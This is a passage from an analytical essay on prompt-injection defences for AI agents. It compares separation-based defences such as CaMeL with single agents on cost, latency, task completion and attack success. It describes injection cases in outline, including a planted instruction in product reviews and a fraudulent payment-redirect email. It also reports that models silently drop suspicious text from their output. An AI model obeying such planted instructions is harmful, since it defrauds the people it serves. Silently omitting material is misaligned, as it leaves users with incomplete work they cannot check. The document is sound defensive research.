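With caching, splitting the agent saves about 6 cents instead of $2.40, and even 3,000-token summaries at the three handoffs would use up that saving. A company that split its agent to save on long contexts therefore has little financial reason to keep it split. The price of reading from the cache has also fallen, from a tenth of the ordinary input price with Opus 5, the previous model, to a twentieth with Opus 5.5.

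Cached text expires, which adds a cost to human approval. In October 2025 Anthropic cached text for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price. If the five-minute limit applies and the clerk takes ten minutes to approve the last payment of the 40-step job, the agent has to cache its whole context again, which costs 22 cents instead of just under 1 cent.

### Eleven defences on one benchmark

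The most useful comparison of running costs is in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests ten existing defences and a new one, also called AttriGuard, on a slightly reduced version of AgentDojo. The table gives the results for four of these defences with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard is a simple filter that scans incoming text for injections. AttriGuard runs each step a second time on a reworded copy of the untrusted text, with commands turned into neutral statements, and blocks any tool call that the second run doesn't reproduce. IPIGuard, like CaMeL, plans the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data.

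| Defence | Seconds per task | Input tokens per task | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 11,924 | 57.61% | 16.89% |
| PIGuard | 6.66 | 4,088 | 34.78% | 0.85% |
| AttriGuard | 32.40 | 12,804 | 67.39% | 0% |
| IPIGuard | 102.91 | 43,862 | 73.91% | 3.43% |
| CaMeL | 165.47 | 126,572 | 38.04% | 0% |

CaMeL took about 14 times as long as the undefended agent, and about 7 times as long with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. He et al. describe the slowdown from CaMeL and IPIGuard as "one to two orders of magnitude", which is more than most of their own measurements support. The token counts leave out helper models, so AttriGuard uses more tokens than the table shows.

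The times and token counts come from runs under attack. The attack succeeded against undefended Gemini about a third of the time, and the agent then spent extra time and tokens on the attacker's task. Without an attack, the undefended agent would use less of both, and CaMeL's slowdown would probably be somewhat greater than 14 times. *AgentSentry* (2026), which presents another defence, reports results with and without an attack separately. An undefended agent averaged 13,797 tokens under attack and 4,654 without one, although the mix of tasks also differed. The defence multiplied token use by 1.99 under attack and by 2.51 without one.

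None of the three simplest filters slowed the agent on either model, and PIGuard seems to have made it faster. He and colleagues attribute this to shorter contexts, since a filter removes text. But the agent apparently needed much of that text. Under the same attack, it completed 11% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 33% with no defence and 42% with CaMeL. Dividing the average time by these rates gives 35 seconds per completed task with no defence, 61 with PIGuard and 392 with CaMeL.

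Measurements of CaMeL's token use vary widely. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o and no attacks. CaMeL took 17.30 seconds per task, compared with 4.98 for the undefended agent, but used 37% fewer tokens. The medians from Bhagwatkar and colleagues show CaMeL using about twice as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the Gemini figure from He and colleagues is nearly eleven times as many. The choice of model probably explains part of the variation. When CaMeL's program fails, the privileged model gets the error message and tries to repair the program, so a model that often writes faulty programs can use many more tokens. The GPT-4o test also left out the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration.

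CaMeL was slower in all of these tests. In the GPT-4o test, the delay was worst where a later step depended on the results of an earlier one. CaMeL took about twice as long as the undefended agent on office tasks and completed 72.5% of them, against the undefended agent's 75%. On travel bookings it took five times as long and completed 25%, against 70%. The defence in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which also plans in isolation, used less than half the tokens of several rivals but still slowed the agent.

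### Failed tasks and rescued ones

CaMeL completed almost 20 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent on Gemini, and almost 23 points fewer on Llama. These losses are much larger than the seven-point loss in Google DeepMind's own test. But both models are fairly old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest 2026 models lost less than weaker ones.

On Gemini, by contrast, the agent completed more tasks with IPIGuard than without a defense, 73.91% against 57.61%. In the runs, He and colleagues found that Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, which ended the task. IPIGuard works out in advance which tool calls depend on which others and enforces that order, so the agent stalled less often. It is also more permissive than CaMeL and lets the agent make additional calls that only read data. These calls help the agent adapt to what it finds,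 but they also give attackers more opportunities, and 3.43% of attacks succeeded.

A fixed plan can therefore improve an agent's work as well as protect the agent, but the improvement seems to depend on a recurring fault in one model. With Llama, the agent completed 57.61% of the tasks under IPIGuard and 59.78% with no defense.

Defences that inspect text or actions lose tasks mostly through false alarms. In the GPT-4o comparison, most of them had a false-alarm rate of around 10%, enough to explain most of their lost tasks. Task Shield was an exception. It raised many false alarms but completed 83.51% of the tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 80.41%. When Task Shield suspects an injection, it tells the agent to return to the user's task instead of stopping the agent. This kept the work going but used about 501,000 tokens per task, more than sixty times the undefended agent's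 total.

A stronger agent doesn't necessarily lose fewer tasks to a filter, because the filter makes its mistakes before the agent sees the text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model. Without a defence, the model completed 89.5% of ordinary tasks, and fewer than 10% of a standard set of attacks succeeded. PIGuard stopped all of those attacks but cut task completion to 54.4%, and new attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

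### Text that disappears

A company that merges its agent's parts would presumably rely on the model itself to resist injections. That resistance also has a drawback that the usual tests don't measure. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines what models do with suspicious text that they don't obey. A model may treat the text as ordinary material or leave it out. The attack fails in both cases, so the model gets the same security score.

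The difference matters whenever the user needs the whole document. A note on the paper, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), gives the example of a model translating product reviews into Spanish. One sentence in the reviews is an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A good translator would translate that sentence like any other. If the model drops it, the translation still reads fluently, and a user who speaks no English couldn't tell that anything was missing.

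Hermon and colleagues built 1,168 examples in which obeying, processing and ignoring a planted question lead to different answers. In one, a model has to list the universities mentioned in a document, and the planted question is which state Stanford is in. If the answer contains "California", the model obeyed the question. If the list includes Stanford, the model processed the question as part of the document, and if neither appears, it ignored the question. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the question, and fidelity is the share in which it didn't ignore the question.

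Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences, and none did well on both security and fidelity. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. SecAlign, a method that trains a model to resist injections, raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity. In a further test with 252 agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack, but their fidelity was only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. The tests didn't let attackers adapt to the defences, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

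An honest supplier's email may well contain a sentence such as "please send future payments to our new account". A model that avoids obeying documents by skipping instructions might leave this out, and the company would go on paying the old account. Hermon and colleagues give a rule for when skipping is worthwhile. If *F* is the cost of losing a harmless passage and *S* is the cost of obeying a malicious one, a system should drop a passage when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

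*F*/(*F* + *S*).

Suppose losing the supplier's sentence costs $20 in staff time and obeying an attacker costs $2,000. A single-agent assistant should then drop anything with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious, which would include many honest emails. If a boundary limits the damage from a deceived reader to $20, the threshold rises to 50% and the reader can keep far more of the text. By this reasoning, separation should improve fidelity as well as security. This is still a conjecture, because none of the defences in the study gives the parts of an agent different permissions. A reader that runs on an off-the-shelf model would also skip whatever text that model already tends to skip.

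Better training may reduce the problem without separation. Hermon and colleagues took a small model already trained with SecAlign and trained it further to prefer processing suspicious text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the further training did not include, the share of planted text the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed less than 1%.

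### Cheaper tokens and a slower fall in waiting

The tokens that separation uses are quickly getting cheaper. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. In November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported a 21% fall in one month, based on business spending through the payments company Ramp.

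These indexes average what customers pay, so they overstate the saving for a company that keeps the same model. They fall when agents do longer tasks and reuse more cached text, and when businesses switch to cheaper models. For example, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp's platform dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Over a longer period, *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. A buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability saves much more by moving to newer, cheaper models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the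 benchmark.

On Gemini, CaMeL used about 137,000 more input and output tokens per task than the undefended agent. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost 14 cents. In the earlier invented example, the boundary prevented 10 cents' worth of fraud per invoice, so a company with these costs would lose money on the boundary even if it bore every fraud loss itself. If token prices halve, the overhead falls to 7 cents and the boundary saves more than it costs, although the divided agent still uses nearly twelve times as many tokens as the undefended one.

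Waiting times are falling more slowly than running costs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the cost of running the model at 40% below that of Opus 5. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that it generates responses a little over 30% faster, which shortens the wait by about 23%. For the single invoice, the divided assistant's time would fall from 42 seconds to 32 and the monolithic one's from 24 to 18. Separation would then add 14 seconds to the clerk's wait instead of 18, but the divided assistant would still take 1.75 times as long.

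Tokens can get cheaper without tasks getting faster. Providers can lower the price by serving many customers at once on the same chips, but the steps in a single task still have to happen in order. With more chips, a company can process more invoices at the same time, but the agent that pays an invoice still has to wait for the agent that reads it. Better hardware also improves speed less than one might expect. In a model of the economics of running language models, Epoch AI found that network delays between chips are a critical bottleneck, and that the speed of writing tokens grows roughly with the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make a model only about 26% faster.

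Companies can pay for more speed, and this too has become cheaper. In February 2026, Willison called the price of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster "hefty". For long contexts, it would cost $60 per million input tokens, six times the normal price. By November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), a speed-up of up to 2.5 times on Anthropic's newest models cost only double the normal price. If every step sped up by that much, the divided assistant would pay the invoice in about 17 seconds, faster than the monolithic one at normal speed, but a competitor that bought the same speed for a monolithic assistant would need less than 10 seconds.

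Lower token prices don't reduce the cost of tasks that fail because of separation. Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour needs five minutes to finish each invoice that the assistant couldn't. The 20-point drop in completion that He and colleagues measured for CaMeL on Gemini would then cost an average of 49 cents per invoice, more than three times the 14 cents for tokens. Even the seven-point drop in Google DeepMind's own test would cost about 18 cents.

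## What better models do to the case for several agents

Extra tokens and waiting are easier to accept if several agents also do the work better than one, as they often did in early tests. The second premise of the argument for collapse is that this benefit disappears as models improve. Researchers have now tested this premise fairly directly.

### The same work, organised five ways

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They gave the same tasks, tools and instructions to a single agent and to four kinds of team, and varied only the model and how the agents were organised. Each team as a whole had roughly as much computation as the single agent. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine partway through, which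 left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation.

| Organisation | How it works | Extra turns | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and their answers are joined unchecked | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another in rounds | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
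| Centralised | A lead agent hands out work and checks the results | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus messages among the others | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) sometimes describes the overhead as tokens, but the percentages match the turn counts, which rise from 7.2 for the single agent to 44.3 for the hybrid team. Because the total budget was fixed, a team that used more turns to coordinate had less of it left for the task.

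Three of the four teams did about as well as the single agent on average, but their results varied widely across the six benchmarks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
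| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The logs of individual runs help explain the extremes. To assess a merger, three agents can read regulatory news, read company filings and look at operations at the same time, and a lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent did these searches one after another and ran out of budget before it had searched widely enough. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to craft a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

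The error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent (unchecked) teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where a lead agent checks the work, estimate from the tokens in the logs how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how many more mistakes teams make than a single agent. The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of their tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, while centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Checking by a lead agent does seem to catch accidental mistakes, but the study included no attackers, so it can't show whether a lead agent would catch a planted instruction.

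### A threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that more agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The reasoning is that coordination adds about the same overhead on an easy benchmark as on a hard one, but an easy one has fewer failures for it to prevent.

The table fits this rule only above 45%, where the best result for any team was a gain of 5.6%. Below 45%, teams gained a great deal on financial analysis and very little on command-line tasks. A low success rate therefore leaves room for a team to help, but the benefit depends on whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

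The statistical support for the threshold is modest. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation among combinations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula that uses only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360. The full formula is better at ranking than at predicting exact scores, and it picks the best organisation for 87% of the combinations left out.

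The evidence for the threshold itself is also questionable. It depends on a term in the formula that combines the single agent's success with the number of agents. Results from the same benchmark aren't independent of one another, and there are only six benchmarks. After correcting for this, Kim and colleagues treat the term as a pattern and not a confirmed effect. The effect of single-agent success by itself holds up after the correction, but it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for teams too. They count this as confirmation of the threshold, which seems too generous.

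A more direct check supports them better. On software repair and command-line work, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). However, each arrangement of agents attempted only 20 tasks per pair, so any one success rate could be off by about 20 points. The threshold is described in the journal version as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. A developer can test a single agent first and, if it succeeds more than half the time, expect little from adding others.

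All nine models are now old, and newer ones succeed more than 45% of the time on more tasks. But people give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed only a third of the time. The performance benefit of teams may therefore move to harder tasks rather than disappear, as long as those tasks can be divided.

### The same teams with a newer model

Kim and colleagues compared models at one point in time. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues took teams that had clearly beaten a single agent when run on an early ChatGPT model and reran them on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

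| Task | ChatGPT, one agent → team | Gemini, one agent → team | Single agent's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63%, then 31% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33%, then 6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35%, then 13% |

(Gao and colleagues give the first improvement as 10.7 points, but their own success rates make it 20.7.)

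A team can't add much to an agent that already solves 94% of the problems, so a smaller gain was inevitable. The last column, calculated from their figures, allows for this by showing the net share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated. That share fell too, so teams helped the newer model less, even relative to the number of problems it failed. The ChatGPT results come from the papers that introduced the teams, and differences in set-up may account for some of the change.

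On nine datasets, the teams used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens as the single agent. The highest figure comes from AIME, a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, where teams also kept a consistent lead.

Gao and colleagues trace the teams' failures to three causes. On most problems, one difficult step decided the outcome and dividing up the rest made no difference, so both systems succeeded or both failed. In other cases an agent got too much advice, as when reviewers raised so many unlikely special cases that the programmer broke working code. Information also disappeared in handoffs. In a debate over one math problem, an agent found the correct answer, 55, but a summary for the next round left it out, and the agent then settled on 28.

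They suggest using both systems and sending each request to whichever suits it, which improved accuracy by 1.1% to 12% and cut costs by up to 20%. This is a sensible way to improve performance, but it would weaken a safety boundary. If an invoice assistant sent simple bills to a single agent and difficult ones to the four-part version, an attacker could bypass the split by sending a simple bill.

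### Why one agent should win on equal terms

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported advantages of teams come from using more computation. They also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win when computation is equal. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. The team produces *M* from *C*, so a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

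*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that holds the full context could always write the messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The best possible use of the context therefore can't be worse than the best possible use of the messages.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and equal limits on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% correctly, compared with 37.9% for a chain of agents that each did one step and 38.8% for a debate. With 10,000 tokens, the debate nearly matched the single agents' 42.6%, at 42.0%, but the chain reached only 38.7%. Teams did clearly better only with a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for either system to reason usefully.

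Real models don't make the best possible use of a long context, so Tran and Kiela also tested them on deliberately damaged text. When 30% of the text was replaced with random words, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the chain did clearly better. When irrelevant sentences on similar topics were added, the single agent kept a smaller lead. Splitting seems to help when a model can no longer tell useful text from misleading text. That is a little like the problem of prompt injection, except that injected text is written to persuade the model and random words are not. Tran and Kiela also say that their study leaves out tools and safety constraints.

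The mathematics shows what a safety boundary gives up. The reader's five-field form is a message *M* that discards most of the email, including the supplier's explanation of a late delivery and the attacker's instructions. An ideal agent wouldn't need the form, because it would read both, use the explanation and ignore the instructions. The inequality is about that ideal agent, and doesn't guarantee that a real model will behave like one when it has the attacker's text in its context and access to the bank.

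Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a more general theory of when teams win on a fixed budget. Three things limit a team in it: how much one agent can read, how much the messages lose, and how often agents make the same mistakes. The last is easy to illustrate. If *N* agents estimate a number, each with error variance *v* and with correlation *ρ* between their errors, the average of their estimates has variance

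*v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

With *ρ* at 0.5, ten agents reduce the variance by 45%, but even a thousand can't reduce it by more than half. Liu and colleagues also show that if one agent could read everything, giving it all the information would always be at least as good as passing the information up through a hierarchy. Models that handle longer contexts well therefore remove one of the main reasons to split work among agents for performance.

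### One model in place of a team

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), researchers used a single agent to do the work of a team, without any training. They did this for teams whose members all ran on the same model, with one agent playing every role in a single conversation. When it was another role's turn, the software added that role's instructions to the end of the conversation and left the earlier text unchanged.

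Success rates barely changed on most benchmarks, and costs often fell because of prompt caching. On one set of programming problems, the score stayed at 78.8% while the cost fell from 39 to 28 cents. On a set of questions that draw on several documents, the cost fell from $1.44 to 53 cents, but the score dropped from 72.1 to 68.4. The researchers estimated these savings instead of measuring them, because they couldn't control the provider's cache. When they ran an open model on their own hardware, the time per task hardly changed.

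In the invoice assistant, this would put the payer's instructions directly below the strangers' emails. The logs would still show a reader, a payer and a checker, but all three would share one context.

The paper proves that one agent can reproduce a team exactly, given a few technical conditions. But the proof assumes that every member of the team already sees the same history, so there is no information boundary to lose. The saving from merging also depends on shared information, because it comes from text that several roles would otherwise process separately. The more text the roles already share, the more merging saves, and roles with no text in common would save nothing. For the invoice assistant, the shared text would mainly be standing instructions, which a company might be able to cache without merging anything.

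Training can take the merger further. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of a model debate problems in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. It kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, especially where an agent corrected itself after criticism, and trained smaller single models on it. In the most reliable method, another model scores each step of the reasoning, and the single model learns by trying out answers and adjusting towards those with higher scores (reinforcement learning). The trained models improved by an average of 4.8% and performed nearly as well as the full team, although they improved less on unfamiliar kinds of problem. These tasks didn't involve tools, but *Chain-of-Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to train a model that uses tools and solves a whole task the way a team would.

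*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as a general shift from teams that developers build by hand to models that learn collaboration in training. According to the survey, hand-built teams are fundamentally limited because the model itself never learns their strategies.

That limitation is an advantage for a safety boundary, because ordinary software can inspect the form a reader sends to a payer and refuse it. When one model has been trained to read, check its own work and then pay, there is no form to inspect. The model may well check its work better than before, but text that misleads it can also mislead the checking. A developer could still run the trained model as four separate parts with different permissions, but the split would no longer make the assistant better at its job.

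### The case for more agents

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that systems of several agents will become nearly universal as tasks get longer. Agents that work in parallel can try several approaches and finish sooner. They can also use memory more efficiently, because each keeps a shorter context.

Epoch's main example is Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigns searches to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

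The comparison didn't limit the team and the single agent to the same number of tokens. Anthropic's teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its single agents about 4 times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests. This fits Tran and Kiela's claim that much of a team's advantage is extra computation. But a company may not care whether a better answer comes from extra computation, especially if a single agent couldn't make good use of that many tokens in one context.

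Teams of different models may have a more lasting advantage. *MoCo* (2026) compared many ways to combine models on 25 datasets and found that most methods beat a model working alone in 61.0% of settings on average, with gains of up to 25.8%. Most of the teams in the studies above ran on a single model, so their members were likely to share blind spots. When Kim and colleagues mixed models for web research, teams with a lead agent did worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model, by an average of 12.6 points, while debating teams gained 2 points. A strong model also helped more among the subagents than in the lead. This is a small reason for caution for a company hoping to save money with a cheap reader, although filling in five fields is much easier than web research.

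Current models don't work together especially well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who found that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight models, found that more capable models weren't reliably more cooperative, even when they lost nothing by helping and the instructions asked for it. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the view of Epoch, which expects developers to train models specifically to coordinate, and expects the fixed roles that developers now write by hand to fade away as a result.

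### Losing a side benefit

Even if Epoch is completely right about teams, the safety boundaries between agents might all disappear. Agents that search in parallel can share every permission, like the ten copies of the invoice assistant. Developers can most easily assign different permissions when roles are fixed. If a lead agent instead decides during the task how many subagents to start and what each may do, and it has already read a malicious email, the attacker may influence those decisions. Software could prevent this by setting a limit on permissions that no agent can raise, but a team can be fast without that limit.

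The splits that improve performance are often different from the ones that limit harm. Financial research can be split into similar jobs that run side by side, but the invoice assistant is split between reading strangers' text and spending money, which have to happen in order. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did worst on work with a strict order. Their Minecraft teams did worse than single agents partly because the token budget was fixed and the work was divided pointlessly. A sensibly divided assistant with extra tokens should therefore lose much less performance, though there is little reason to expect a gain.

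These comparisons show *b*, the performance benefit of splitting in the deployer's comparison, shrinking and sometimes becoming negative. They provide no evidence about *H*, the harm that a boundary prevents, because none of them measured attacks or gave the members of a team different permissions for safety. *H* could also shrink as developers train models to resist injection, but we can learn little about *H* from a model's score on mathematics problems.

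The loss of *b* can still decide the matter. In the earlier invented example, separation costs 5 cents per invoice and prevents 10 cents' worth of fraud. Leaving aside any cost that outsiders impose for dropping the boundary, the company saves money by keeping it only if its own share of the fraud losses is greater than

(*c* − *b*)/*H*.

The company needs to bear more than 20% of the losses if splitting also saves 3 cents, more than 50% if it saves nothing, and more than 80% if it makes the work 3 cents worse.

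Better models can also reduce the drawbacks of separation. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the teams improved with the newer model, though less than the single agent did. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced the performance of the strongest models less than that of the others. So as models improve, a company is less likely to split its agent for better results, but it may lose fewer finished tasks if it splits the agent for safety.

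## How agents are built in practice

Cost can push firms to merge the parts of an agent only if those parts are separate. Published surveys of working agents suggest that few firms divide an agent for safety, and that most limit the possible harm by restricting what the whole agent can do. This evidence is indirect, because the surveys count calls, steps and models rather than safety boundaries.

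### Requests that call one service

Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it can observe how its customers' agents run. Its *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from more than a thousand customers up to March 2026. It found that 59% of requests to agents made a single call to a service (a program that other programs call over a network), and 18% made three or more. Datadog concluded that agents are "still largely monolithic".

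The number of service calls is a poor measure of safety boundaries. Datadog would count one call if all four parts of the invoice assistant ran inside one service, even if each had its own context and permissions, but it would count three for three services that shared one bank password. Datadog's note on methods also describes the measure differently, as the number of model calls an application makes to a service. If so, some of the 59% may be simple applications that call a model once and never loop.

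Datadog's finding that most agents are simple is fairly credible. Its customers use cloud platforms more than most companies do, and it benefits when they build complicated systems that need monitoring. Both should make Datadog more likely to find split-up agents.

Its figures also show that developers' standing instructions made up 69% of the text that models read, and that only 28% of calls to models that support prompt caching read anything from the cache. In the earlier 40-step example, caching cut the single agent's input cost from $3.92 to $0.41. Many firms apparently still pay closer to the uncached price, so splitting a long job could save them money, but giving each part its own long instructions would cost them more than it would with caching.

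More calls also mean more failures. In March 2026, 2% of model calls returned an error, and nearly a third of those errors occurred because customers exceeded a provider's usage limit. The monolithic assistant makes six calls to pay an invoice, and the divided one makes sixteen if its checker is a model. If each call fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, 11% of the monolithic assistant's jobs and 28% of the divided one's will have at least one error. Software can usually retry a failed call, but the clerk has to wait for the retry.

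### Delay, cost and security

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, received 1,340 responses from people in the field to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in November and December 2025. Quality was the most common barrier to putting agents into production, at 32%, and delay came second, at 20%. Respondents mentioned cost less often than in previous years. If these responses are typical, delay is more likely than cost to make a firm merge its agent's parts.

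In firms with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9%, ahead of latency. Only 18% of respondents worked at firms that large, so the 24.9% is about 60 people. A firm worried about security won't necessarily split up its agents, since it can also postpone the launch or take away the agent's tools. The overall ranking mostly reflects smaller technology companies, because 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% at firms with fewer than 100 people.

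Delay seems to matter less for agents that are already in use. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the deployed agents in the survey, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, including some that build voice agents.

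These results don't really contradict LangChain's. LangChain asked what prevents deployment, while Pan and colleagues counted agents already deployed, and an agent too slow for its users may never have been deployed. The interviewed teams also considered the cost of running a model negligible next to the wages of the doctors and engineers it assists. For such background work, an extra 18 seconds and 14 cents per invoice would be little reason to remove a boundary. The pressure to remove one is much stronger for a voice agent, because a caller notices every pause.

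### Limits around the whole agent

In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers set the sequence of steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely, and that team used a sandbox and ran tests before anything reached the real system.

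A fixed sequence of steps protects an agent in much the same way as the plan-then-execute pattern, since text in a document can't add a step. The protection is weaker within a step, because if the same model reads the document and can use that step's tools, malicious text can still cause it to misuse them.

The interviewed teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security. They said they got security mostly as a side effect of other restrictions. One agent that investigates outages can write a bug report but can't change the system. Others work in sandboxes or have only the access rights of the employee who uses them. These limits apply to the agent as a whole, and a single agent with read-only access can do much less harm than one that can pay bills. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it has any way to send text to outsiders, and 69%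 of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

Half of the interviewed teams combined several models, but not for security. They sent simple work to cheaper models, added models for speech or chemistry, or kept an old model running because their instructions no longer worked properly on the new one. A better or cheaper general model could remove most of these reasons.

Firms may loosen the limits around whole agents first. A firm that trusts a newer model might let it run fifty steps instead of five, or give a read-only agent permission to make changes. The agent could then do more harm, which makes separation more valuable. But the firm would have to add a boundary it never had, and under deadline that seems less likely than keeping an old one. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates,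 but their interviews are the best available account of why teams build agents this way.

### What four frameworks do by default

An agent framework is a library that supplies the loop, the tool calls and the handoffs. Datadog found that the share of organisations using one rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Many mature teams write their own loop instead, including 17 of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed. For teams that use a framework, its default settings probably determine which boundaries exist.

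| Framework | What the next agent sees | What it may do | How actions are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The whole earlier conversation | Use the tools its developer lists | The developer turns on approval or checks for each tool |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | All user and agent messages, but not tool results | Use the tools its developer lists | The developer turns on approval for each tool |
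| Google Agent Development Kit | Whatever other agents write to a shared store | Use the tools its developer attaches, under the agent's identity or the user's | The developer adds the checks |
| LangChain Deep Agents | Only the task it receives | Use all the main agent's tools, unless the developer replaces the list | The main agent's approval settings carry over |

(The first two rows describe handoffs, in which one agent passes the whole job to another.)

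In OpenAI's framework, if an invoice assistant's reading agent hands over to its paying agent, the paying agent sees the strangers' emails by default. The two agents have different tools but see the same text, so an attacker's instruction still reaches the agent that can pay. A developer can prevent this with a filter, and OpenAI's *Handoffs* includes a ready-made one that removes tool calls from the history.

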